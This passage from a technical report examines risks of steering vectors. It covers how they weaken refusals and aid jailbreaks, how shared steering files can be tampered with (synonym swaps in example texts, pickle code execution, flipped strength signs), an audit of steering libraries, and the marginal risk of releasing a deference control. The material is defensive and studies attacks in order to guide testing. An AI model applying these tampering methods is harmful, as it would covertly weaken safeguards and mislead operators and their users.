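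In every model except the smallest, vectors that pointed more strongly against refusal did more to help the attack. The same amount of overlap had a larger effect in larger models. In Qwen 32B, a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.1 would raise attack success by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a vector with no overlap. In Llama 7B, the difference would be about 4 points. A lab could easily dismiss a similarity this small. Each correlation comes from only nine vectors, so the exact figures are uncertain.

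Although the correlations were strong, the repair removed only 15% to 25% of the average change in the five larger models. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, of which r is only one, and that later layers may restore part of what the repair removes. If so, overlap with r may predict the damage well because it tends to occur alongside overlap with the other directions, which the repair leaves in place.

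Goyal and Daumé's results also suggest that making a vector perpendicular to a direction for proper refusals is not enough to protect safeguards. One of their five methods does this before using its vector, and safe responses to jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points across the four models.

### A dispute over the cause

Korznikov and colleagues compared the refusal direction with the 30 features that broke the most refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027. For the feature that broke 35 refusals, it was 0.005. They conclude that overlap with the refusal direction does not explain their results and that steering interferes with more complex processing inside the model.

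The results with random vectors support the same conclusion. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Yet 387 of the 1,000 random vectors broke at least five refusals each.

Korznikov and colleagues found that a vector that broke one refusal was often little more likely than any other vector to break a second one. This counts against the overlap explanation. A long vector can push noticeably along a direction it barely overlaps with, but if pushes along one shared direction were breaking the refusals, they should break the same borderline ones each time.

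Both groups may be right about the vectors they studied. Li and colleagues measured average effects for broad traits, some of which overlap with refusal. Korznikov and colleagues found that vectors with almost no overlap caused scattered failures on particular requests. A large negative overlap is a good reason to expect weaker refusals, but a lab can't conclude that its control is safe just because the overlap is close to zero.

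Another possible repair is to include safety examples when making the vector. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues built a compliance vector from both harmless and harmful prompts. It weakened safeguards less than the original vector did, on direct requests and under attack. But Goyal and Daumé also used safety examples, and their steered models still became easier to jailbreak. So a lab that uses either repair still has to test the finished control.

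### Why tests of the unsteered model are not enough

A lab might reason that the model's developer has already tested its refusals. Those tests show whether the model refused, but not how close it came to answering. Xiong and colleagues describe a simplified model of refusal that makes the problem clear. Suppose that a model computes a harmfulness score, w·h, from its activations and refuses whenever the score is above zero. Steering changes the score to

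w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

Suppose two harmful requests score 5 and 1, and the control lowers every score by 2. The unsteered model refuses both. The steered model still refuses the first, whose score is now 3, but answers the second, whose score is −1. A jailbreak that lowers scores by another 4 would get the steered model to answer the first request too, but it would fail on that request without the control.

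Real models are more complicated, but Xiong and colleagues found some evidence for this account. Steering changed the model's word probabilities most in the first few tokens of a reply, where a model typically starts either to apologise or to help. The rest of the reply tends to continue as it began, so a small push at the start can have a large effect on the whole answer. They also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that about 60% of steered harmful requests fell on the harmless side of a dividing line, but this is weaker evidence because the plotting method distorts distances.

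Tests of general ability cannot replace safety tests either. In four of the six models that Li and colleagues audited, scores on two knowledge tests changed by no more than about 3 points, while attack success in some of the same models changed by dozens of points.

### Testing refusals before release

The lab with the 8-billion-parameter model should send the same harmful requests to the model with the control off and at every strength it plans to offer, in both directions. Testing only the highest strength could miss the most dangerous setting, which may be somewhere in the middle. Cao and colleagues found that harmful answers became more common as strength increased, then less common as the output broke down. Korznikov and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in Falcon3-7B.

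The number of requests matters because failures can be rare and scattered. If a control makes the model answer 4.6% of harmful requests, as random vectors did on average in Llama, a test with ten requests has about a 62% chance of finding no failures. With 100 requests, the chance is below 1%. Even if a steered model refuses all 100, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%. The requests should also cover many kinds of harm. Random vectors made Llama comply with 13% of requests involving fraud, but only 0.1% of those involving sexual content.

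Some of the requests should include published jailbreaks, since these revealed much larger effects than plain requests did. Others should have harmless documents attached, because a deference control may act differently when the context contains a passage. The lab should also check whether the model still obeys a safety rule in the operator's instructions at low settings. It should use random vectors as a comparison, as in its other tests.

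The lab also has to decide how to count nonsense replies. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports a steering condition in which Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6% of replies to harmful requests. Of the replies under steering, 56.2% were nonsense and 42.2% counted as getting past the safeguards. A lab that treated every reply other than a refusal as harmful would report a failure rate of 98.4%. Counting nonsense as safe, as Korznikov and colleagues do, would give 42.2%. Leaving it out of the total, as Li and colleagues do, would give 96.3%, although nonsense was rare in their own tests. The lab should therefore publish separate figures for refusals, harmful answers and nonsense.

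Replies also need to be long enough to judge. In the tests through Goodfire's service, the steered model sometimes began with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful answer. Siu and colleagues generated at most 64 tokens per reply, so they could have missed some such answers.

The lab should test separately for false refusals, using both ordinary questions and harmless ones that sound dangerous. Otherwise, a control that makes the model refuse nearly everything would look safest. The lab should also check that replies to harmless questions remain coherent, because a model that produces nonsense is useless to an honest operator even if it never says anything harmful.

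Agents need separate tests because they can do harm through their actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file, even when their written replies look harmless. Siu and colleagues did not test agents and say it is unclear whether their findings apply to agents. The lab could run harmful tasks in a simulated environment with no access to real accounts, and compare how often the agent completes them with the control on and off. The lab should also include harmless tasks, since an agent that has become worse at everything would complete fewer harmful ones.

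Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, the layers it acts on or its strength changes. Operators who download the control can change all three, and some will apply it to a different version of the model. The lab should therefore publish its harmless test questions and scoring rules with the control, and name the public sets of harmful requests it used, so that operators can test the configuration they run. The same tests might catch a file that someone has deliberately altered, although a careful attacker could design the file to pass.

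## Checking shared control files for tampering

Someone who downloads a control has to rely on tests and files made by another person. Suppose a developer at a law firm wants a chatbot to follow contracts closely, so they download a steering vector labelled "document faithfulness" and add it to the firm's copy of Llama-3.1-8B. If someone has tampered with the file, the firm could weaken its chatbot's safeguards without knowing.

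People already share steering vectors this way. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) point to ready-made vectors for several open-weight models on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. Users of llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, can apply such a vector by setting a single option. People still share vectors much less than whole models.

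### What a download contains

A complete download contains the example texts used to make the vector, the vector itself, recommended settings such as the layer and strength, and code that loads everything. Someone may have reworded the texts or replaced the vector with one that doesn't match them. The recommended strength may be too high or have the wrong sign.

Loading a shared control file can harm the user's computer as well as the model. Many shared files use pickle, a Python format for saving data. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that opening a pickle file can run code hidden inside it. Hugging Face scans uploads for suspicious contents but warns that the scan is not foolproof.

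Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (2026) counted 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of 10,023 recent, popular collections on Hugging Face. Of the 8,859 files with a valid scan result, the site's scanner labelled 21 "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". Warnings on a third of these files don't help users much to decide which to open.

### Small changes to the example texts

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested whether someone could hide a harmful effect in the example texts. They made vectors for four harmless behaviours: replying in Spanish, in French, in lowercase or with bold formatting. They did this for both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, giving eight combinations of model and behaviour. They made each vector from 20 pairs of texts by subtracting one average from another, as Lou and colleagues did.

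They then changed 4% to 6% of the words in the texts, mostly to near-synonyms, such as "message" for "letter", but did not change the instruction for the advertised behaviour. With the resulting vectors, the models answered 20% to 55% of harmful requests. With vectors from the original texts, applied at the same strength, the rate stayed below 11% in seven of the eight pairs.

The altered vectors still worked as advertised. On harmless requests, the share of replies showing the advertised behaviour changed by no more than 11 percentage points, and the largest changes were increases. A user who only checked that the model now replied in Spanish would have had no reason to suspect tampering.

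The exception was the lowercase vector for Gemma. Even with the untampered vector at its recommended strength, the model answered 25% of harmful requests. The vector produced lowercase replies only 14% of the time, which a basic test would have revealed.

Reading the texts is an unreliable way to find the changes. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag texts that seemed harmful or tampered with, and it flagged only 17 of 960 altered texts. Eleven of those were versions of a single text, in which a changed word happened to sound inappropriate for children. The model flagged none of the 320 originals, so a flag is a good reason to reject a download. However, an attacker could run the same review first and replace whatever it catches.

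A deference control may be easier to check, because researchers often build one from a published set of questions and passages. The user can compare the supplied texts word for word with the originals, which would expose any swapped synonyms.

### Why recomputing the vector does not reveal the change

The downloads in this study could include a certificate that lets users confirm that the vector comes from the supplied texts. The user runs the texts through the model, subtracts one average activation from the other and gets the same vector. The harmful vector passes this check because it was calculated correctly from altered texts. Each changed word moves the activations slightly. Random changes would mostly cancel out in the averages, but these changes add up because they push the vector in the same direction.

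Users can still catch a swapped vector by recomputing it, but they have to decide how closely the two must match. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, studied a similar problem in document search, where publishers distribute texts with precomputed vectors that represent them. Recomputed vectors often differ slightly from the originals because of the hardware or the number of texts processed at once. When the researchers set a tolerance wide enough to allow for the differences between two common number formats, an attacker could stay within it and still push the right document out of first place for 98% to 100% of the questions on which it had ranked first.

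Those percentages don't carry over to steering, because search rankings can depend on tiny differences between documents. Users can still adopt one part of the researchers' solution, replacing the supplied values with their own. A user who has recomputed a steering vector can use the new one and delete the download. They then don't need to set a tolerance for differences between the two vectors, and only have to check the texts and settings.

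### Removing the refusal component

Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tested the repair described earlier, which removes a vector's overlap with the refusal direction. It reversed an average of 82% of the increase in attack success caused by the tampering, and changed the advertised behaviour by at most 9 points.

The repair was much less effective against the accidental effects that Li and colleagues measured. It probably worked better here because the attack targeted that one direction. An attacker who expected the repair might look for another way to weaken refusals.

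A user can also reject any vector that is too similar to the direction that suppresses refusal. The original vectors' cosine similarities to that direction were at most 0.10 in absolute value, while the altered ones averaged between 0.22 and 0.59. Aidakhmetov and colleagues repeated their most successful attack on Llama with the similarity capped at 0.10. The attack's success rate fell from 55% to 5.7%, close to the 4.3% for the original vector.

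That result covers one model and one behaviour, and the simulated attacker was still trying to use the same direction. The limit would not stop vectors like those of Korznikov and colleagues, which bypassed refusals with almost no overlap.

### An audit of eight steering libraries

Software could automate some of these checks, but the common tools don't. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source libraries for applying steering vectors, including llama.cpp, and found three weaknesses.

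None of the eight libraries checks a control file's digital signature or its hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file's contents change. All of them give a loaded control too much power. It can read the activations at any layer and change them by any amount, and in every library except llama.cpp it can also access the computer's files. None monitors the model's inputs, outputs or fluency while a control is running.

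A steering tool has to change activations, so some of that power is unavoidable. Libraries could still limit the change to the advertised layer and a maximum size, and applying a list of numbers doesn't require access to files.

Yan and colleagues also report that four libraries can run code when they load a file, which they attribute to pickle. But they list one of the four, EasySteer, with two other formats, and they mark as safe a library that uses PyTorch files, which are often pickles. Users should therefore check the version they install.

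In a demonstration, a package made models favour chosen brands when users asked neutral shopping questions, while the models still refused nearly all harmful requests. A file can therefore pass a refusal test and still slant a model's answers.

Yan and colleagues propose a defence that suppresses unusual changes to activations while the model runs. They state that it cut attack success by 80%, but describe no experiment to support the figure. They also don't report how the defence affects untampered controls, which change activations too.

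Shared files other than vectors can also carry hidden behaviour. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered sparse autoencoders so that models inserted unrequested code into programs, in some cases only when the prompt contained a chosen cue.

### What a signature covers

A signature would help detect changes made to files after publication. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard in which one signature covers a list of hashes for all the files in a release, including settings and datasets.

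*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that publishers often sign a model's weights but not its templates and settings, which an attacker can then change. With a deference control, someone could reverse the sign of the strength in an unsigned settings file, so that a control meant to make the model resist false documents makes it accept them.

Even a complete signature shows only who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. It would still be valid if the publisher had altered the example texts before signing.

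### Hidden changes in deference

Most of these checks would miss a file that covertly changed deference without affecting refusals. Suppose a vector labelled "French replies" also makes a model more likely to repeat false claims from documents in its context. The model would still reply in French and refuse harmful requests as usual. The vector might have no refusal component to remove, and the texts used to compute it would contain nothing harmful. Its signature would be valid, and recomputing the vector from those texts would give the same result.

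A broad safety test could make a tampered control file look like an improvement. Part of the test set that Siu and colleagues published gives a model a higher score for following passages that contradict its stored knowledge, so a file that secretly made the model defer more to its context would raise the score on that part. Users should therefore investigate unexpected gains in score as well as losses.

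The developer could find the change only by giving the model false passages and comparing its answers with the vector on and off. This change is expected if the file is advertised as a deference control, so the developer should then look for changes in other kinds of deference, such as following instructions planted in documents.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues targeted only refusals, and nobody appears to have tested whether the attack on example texts also works for deference. If it does, testing has a good chance of revealing the tampering, because a plain steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the prompt. It can't turn off during a test, as a package with its own code could.

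### Comparing the file with one's own vector

A user can also make a vector for the same behaviour from new examples, which an attacker has had no chance to alter, and compare it with the shared one. But even untampered vectors can differ widely. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors for Llama-2-7B varied widely when made from 5 to 30 examples. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99, but changing only the format of the prompts produced similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

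A vector also depends on the method used to produce it. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) compared vectors from two methods and found similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, although the vectors had similar effects on the models' replies.

A tampered vector, by contrast, can stay close to the original. If the original is at right angles to the refusal direction and the tampered one has a similarity of c to that direction, the similarity between the two vectors can be as high as

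√(1 − c²)

Aidakhmetov and colleagues found average values of c from 0.22 to 0.59, for which this gives 0.98 to 0.81. A tampered vector could therefore look more like the user's own than an honest vector made with a different prompt format. Comparing how the two vectors change the model's answers is more useful. If the user's own vector works about as well, the user doesn't need the download.

### An order of checks

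The developer at the law firm should check the file format first, because opening an unsafe file can do damage before any other check begins.

1. Accept only a format that stores data without code, such as safetensors. An outside review described in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* found no critical flaw that would let such a file run code. Load it with a library the firm already trusts, and don't run any code that comes with the download.

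2. Check that the signature belongs to the expected publisher and covers the texts, vector and settings. If there is no signature, compare the file's hash with one that the publisher has posted elsewhere.

3. Compare the example texts with their original source, and have a person and a language model review any that are new. Then recompute the vector and use the result in place of the supplied one. If the download has no texts, the remaining checks matter more.

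4. Test the model with the control off and on, at the strength the firm will use. At the lowest attack success rate in the study of altered texts, 20%, a test with 20 harmful requests has about a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Weaker effects need more requests. Neutral questions should cover product recommendations, false passages, users' opinions and harmless planted instructions.

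5. Build a second vector from a few hundred of the firm's own examples, using the publisher's method and prompt format, and run it through the same tests. Reject the download if it changes something that the firm's vector does not.

6. Once the control is in use, record the file's hash, the layer and the strength for every reply, and review a sample of replies regularly. An alarm for garbled text is not enough, because the altered vectors left the models' fluency in its normal range. With these records, the developer can rerun a suspicious question with the control off and see whether the answer changes.

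## Estimating what release adds when the weights are already public

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can already steer it, fine-tune it or give it a misleading prompt. A lab that publishes a deference control for such a model therefore has to estimate the marginal risk, which is the harm the release makes possible beyond what people could already cause. Even a dangerous control may add little risk if the people who would misuse it could get the same result another way.

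A simple calculation shows what the lab needs to know. Let n₀ be the number of dishonest operators who would build a deference control for themselves, n₁ the number who would use a public one, and s the share of the newcomers who could have deceived their users just as well by other means. Then

added misuse = (n₁ − n₀) × (1 − s)

Suppose 5 operators would build a control themselves, 25 would use a public one, and 80% of the extra 20 could have used a hidden prompt instead. Release then adds 4 cases of misuse. If only half of the 20 had a good substitute, it adds 10. Nobody has real figures for these quantities, but there is some evidence about each.

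### What the lab's control would make possible

The lab's control is for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and each kind of misuse has a different substitute.

| Aim | What already works | What the published vector adds |
|---|---|---|
| Make a chatbot repeat false documents | More text that supports the claim | Little, at least in Llama |
| Make a chatbot ignore users' corrections | A hidden instruction | Possibly a stronger effect, and no text for users to find |
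| Teach a model one particular falsehood | Fine-tuning | Nothing, because the control contains no claims |
| Get answers to harmful requests | Models with their refusals already removed | Almost nothing |
| Trick honest operators into using a tampered file | Altered copies of vectors that people already share | One more file to imitate, from a lab that people trust |

Releasing the vector would most help an operator who wants a chatbot to ignore corrections. Minder and colleagues found that steering an ordinary Llama model worked better than a written instruction, so a prompt would not fully replace the vector. But that operator runs the model and could build the same control, so how much the release adds depends on how many such operators would take the trouble to build it themselves.

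### Reasons to think release adds little

The basic method has been public for years. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a steering method from August 2023 that needs no optimisation and works with a single pair of examples. Lou and colleagues' method needs more examples, but it uses only ordinary runs of the model on questions with and without a false passage, and its code is public.

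An attacker may not need examples at all. Each layer of a language model has thousands of units called neurons alongside its attention heads. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore has its own steering vector, which the model applies in some contexts and not in others. Shone and Dunlap (2026), one of whom was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether these vectors could be used directly in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open-weight models based on which passages activated them and what they contributed to the output. The chosen neurons' vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did, with no further training and no labelled examples.

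Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so its public weights already contain about 459,000 such vectors. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict their behaviour, which should make it easier to search for a useful one. However, the steering result is about steering in general and doesn't establish whether any single neuron shifts deference.

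AI agents can also do some of the work. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a widely read blog post, described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics without training it. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that Astra had in effect built a steering vector. The prompt mentioned that the small model might be getting stuck in loops but did not suggest a fix. Astra confirmed the problem, wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, and used them to compute the vector. A dishonest operator who knows nothing about activations might likewise get a deference control by asking an agent for one.

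Deference may be harder to isolate than repetition. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) derived vectors for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a MacBook, using only a few words related to the desired behaviour. The vectors worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but were brittle for complex behaviours that a few words can't capture, which probably include deference.

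Someone who mainly wants a model without refusals does not need a deference control. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 Hugging Face repositories linked to the removal of safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They include 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies. An AI classifier sorted the repositories and no person checked its labels, so the totals are approximate. Other counts are of the same order of magnitude. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000.

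### What easier tools have changed

The same models provide the best evidence that it matters how easy a method is to use. Researchers published a method for removing refusals by changing activations in 2024, but using it took some knowledge of how language models work. In November 2025, a free tool reduced the job to a single command. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Over those four and a half months, the number of people or groups who had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055, so first-time publishers went from about 29 a month to about 92.

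The tool explains only part of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or about 183 of the 338 a month. The other 155 are still well above the earlier 89, so other factors must have contributed, perhaps better base models or growing interest. Some of the tool's users would also have managed without it. Even so, a large part of the rise came after a change in convenience rather than knowledge, and a lab that releases a ready-made vector would be making the same kind of change.

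Ease of installation also seems to matter. 10a Labs also counted applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that use uncensored models. The number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began to accelerate months before the one-command tool appeared, when a popular registry was making such models easy to install. Of the 1,643 applications, 43% mention that registry in their instructions and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. A deference vector offered as a menu option in a popular program would probably reach far more people than the same file on a lab's website.

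Most people who use a shared model didn't make it. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads. One person or automated system can download a model many times, so there are fewer users than downloads, but users must still far outnumber makers.

A weakness of this comparison is that many people clearly want models that never refuse, but nobody knows how many want a model that ignores corrections. If few do, an easier tool would attract few new users.

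### Eight kilobytes and a few days' work

The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a steering vector for one layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes each, the file size is

4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes

or about 8 kilobytes. The model's own weights take up about 16 gigabytes, roughly two million times as much. Anyone can paste the vector into an email or a forum post, so once a few people have it, the lab can't recall it.

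Even large files are hard to withdraw once published. On average, people repackaged each original uncensored model 2.4 times, and others made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models. When an original disappears from Hugging Face, the copies remain available under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites.

How much time release saves depends on who uses the vector. The figures below are guesses for a case where the public code runs without trouble and the published settings suit the user's prompts.

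| Person | Building a control | Using the published vector | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who has steered models before | 16 hours | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Programmer new to steering | 40 hours | 4 hours | 36 hours |
| Operator who can't program | Hires someone or gives up | 1 hour, if an easy tool includes it | Up to the full cost of hiring |

Computing costs hardly matter. Suppose that building the control takes 12,000 short runs to find the direction and 5,000 steered replies to tune it. At two per second, one graphics card finishes in about two and a half hours, which costs around $7 if the card rents for $3 an hour. The programmer's 36 hours cost $3,600 at $100 an hour. That expense would not stop a company that expects to profit from misleading its customers, but it might stop someone who is only curious. If AI agents can do the job unaided, releasing the control saves only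 a few hours.

Part of the saving comes from the tested settings. Hewitt's counterexample showed that a vector's effect can change completely with its strength, so a vector released without a recommended strength may be of little use to a beginner.

### Closed models and hosted services

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, contrasts open-weight models with closed ones such as Claude and GPT, which people can reach only through their developers' services. If a vector for a closed model leaked, it would help only someone who also had the weights, such as an employee or a thief, because outsiders can't add it to the model's activations.

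If the developer instead offers steering as a service, customers who could previously only send prompts can now change activations. They could not have built this control themselves, so little of the resulting misuse would have happened without the service.

A hosted service for open-weight models adds less, because users could run those models themselves, but it removes most of the skill needed to steer them. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* shows how to steer a model in a browser by searching for a feature, choosing a position, setting a strength and clicking a button. In its example, steering with a feature for California changes the model's answer about the capital of Texas to Sacramento.

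### The gap between open and closed models

Closed weights protect against misuse only until an open-weight model is as capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by finding when a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap larger.

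How far open-weight models lag behind also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The lab's vector works only on versions of a model from July 2024, and an operator who wants a capable chatbot will choose something newer. The lab's method can be tried on every new open-weight model, including ones that match the closed models of a few months earlier. If the method works on models that large, which published figures do not yet establish, the risk from publishing it will grow while the risk from the vector shrinks.

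### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare the two effects. Publication helps attackers only if they can apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. It therefore matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a result but couldn't have discovered it. Scientific insight helps the more capable of them, while code helps the less capable. A ready-made vector extends the zone to people who couldn't have used the code.

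Shevlane and Dafoe's account of the debate over GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, shows why one replication doesn't settle how much a release adds to the risk of misuse. OpenAI held back the largest versions in 2019 because of concerns about misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then reproduced the model, partly to show that an attacker could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe respond to such arguments by saying that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable.

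How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they can act on it. A software company can often fix a published flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, which are harder to change. Customers of a deceptive chatbot have a similar problem, because they can't tell whether it uses a deference control just from knowing that such controls exist. Honest operators are better placed, because they can use the same controls to make their models resist planted documents.

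Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that a publication adds little because others have published similar work or soon will. They want each researcher to consider what the whole field should decide. Their objection is a serious problem for reasoning from marginal risk, because a hundred small releases that each look harmless can together make misuse easy. It applies less to the basic method, which can no longer be withdrawn, than to unpublished improvements, such as settings for much larger models.

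*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* makes a more optimistic case for research into how models work. It argues that a tool that explains a model helps safety researchers immediately, while people who want a more capable model still have to turn the explanation into an improvement. The post compares this with biology, where a vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without creating a new threat, unlike making a virus deadlier in order to study it. It acknowledges that some work lacks this advantage and suggests sharing risky results with a select group.

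By that standard, a set of tests that reveals raised deference gives defenders an advantage, but a deference vector does not clearly do so, because honest and dishonest operators can both use it immediately.

### Faster progress and misuse are separate fears

Much of the debate over publishing interpretability research is about a different danger, that understanding models better will help developers build more powerful ones before anyone can make them safe. Some researchers therefore want to keep such work within a small circle. Others answer that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, and that tools improve when many people use them, so secrecy would slow safety research more than capabilities research.

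This fear has some basis, since the deference control could make document tools more useful and Astra's edit shows that steering can raise a small model's scores. But the developers of the most powerful models can learn what they need from the paper alone, so withholding the vector would not slow them. It would affect people who can't rebuild the control, and they are the ones who matter for misuse. To prevent faster progress, a lab would have to withhold the idea, which is already public.

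### What withholding would cost

Safety researchers increasingly need to see inside models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team now puts more effort into monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A deference direction might help an investigator check how heavily an agent relied on a document when it followed a planted instruction. Outsiders can also do such work with published tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a method for turning activations into readable text in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, then released code and trained versions for open-weight models.

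If anyone can make a vector in a week, releasing one adds less to these benefits as well as to the risks. Release mostly helps people, honest or not, who lack the time or skill to make their own. Honest developers of document tools probably outnumber companies that want to block corrections, but each honest user gains only a little, while one deceptive chatbot could mislead thousands of people about a recalled heater or a medicine.

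Honest users may also cause much of the added harm. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that their framework could extend to people who use a technology carelessly. Someone who would not have built a control may install a public one without checking whether it weakens refusals or makes the model obey planted instructions. The lab can reduce this risk by publishing test results and clear warnings, which are of little use to a deceptive operator.

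A lab that withholds the vector can publish it after testing those side effects, but it can't take back a published vector. Until the tests are finished, each honest user has to do a few extra days of work, or less if they can use the code that Lou and colleagues have already released.

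## Choosing how to release a control, and what the law requires

A lab has more choices than posting a control for anyone to download or keeping it secret. The table compares five forms of release.

| Form of release | Who gains | Misuse it stops | Cost to research | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | The lab alone | Misuse by people who would not have found the control themselves | Others repeat the work and never see the lab's warnings | Yes, the lab can publish later |
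| Publish the findings without the vector | Researchers and developers who can rebuild it | Misuse by people who can't rebuild it | Each user spends time rebuilding and may get a different vector | The findings are permanent, but the vector can follow |
| Give vetted researchers access | The researchers the lab accepts | Use by strangers, unless the file leaks | Outsiders can't repeat the experiments, and little-known groups may not get in | Yes for remote access, no for copies of the file |
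| Offer it in a hosted service with limits | Customers, and researchers without their own hardware | Settings outside the limits, and further use by customers the host has caught | Work depends on the host's models and may end when the service does | Yes |
| Publish everything with test results | Everyone, honest or not | Accidental harm by honest operators who read the results | Almost none | No |

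Vetted access can mean sending researchers the file or giving them remote access to the control on the lab's own computers. Suppose the lab sends the file to 20 researchers and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, through carelessness or a break-in. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With remote access, the researchers have no file to leak, and the lab can see how they use the control.

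Secrecy also has a downside for safety. Other teams will probably find similar directions, and some will release them without checking what else they change in the model's behavior. A lab can help those teams by publishing its test questions and results, even if it never publishes its vector.

### What other labs have released

In December 2025, Google DeepMind openly released a much larger set of tools, *Gemma Scope 2*. It includes sparse autoencoders and related tools for every size of Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company believed this was the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), gives the licence as CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone reuse the files if they credit the source.

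Every feature in a sparse autoencoder comes with a direction that could serve as a steering vector, and the largest autoencoders in the release have about a million features each. The tools also cover the chat versions of the models, and Google DeepMind recommends them for studying jailbreaks and refusals. McDougall and colleagues' list of research problems includes fixing jailbreaks and helping to find new ones.

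The Gemma Scope 2 paper reports how accurately the autoencoders reproduce a model's activations, how often features activate, and how well automatic descriptions predict when they activate. It does not assess misuse or report how steering with the features affects refusals. So Gemma Scope 2 is a precedent for publishing everything, but not for testing a control's side effects before release. Gemma Scope 2 is also less convenient for misuse than a labelled deference vector, because a user still has to find the right feature and strength.

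Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) released training code and trained autoencoders for several open models, but only findings for Claude, which is a closed model. One finding was that Claude showed signs of believing it was being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Outsiders can learn from those figures but can't check them on Claude, though they can repeat the method on the open models.

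These autoencoders mainly help people read a model's activations. But one half of each autoencoder turns text back into activations, so someone might try to make a steering vector from a written description. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran descriptions of known features through that half and found that the resulting vectors were almost always a poor match for the features' own directions.

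Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, is a closer precedent for publishing a single behaviour direction. It describes a direction in several open-weight models that is linked to behaving like a helpful assistant. Neuronpedia's demonstration with Anthropic uses this direction to limit how far a model can drift from that behaviour, but someone might also misuse it to encourage the drift.

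Anthropic once combined vetted access with a hosted service for a closed model when it invited developers to apply for a Beta Steering API, an interface for adjusting some of Claude's internal features. Applicants had to describe themselves and their plans, agree not to use steering in products for customers or to bypass Claude's ethical training, and accept that Anthropic could monitor their use and end it at any time.

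### What hosted services allow

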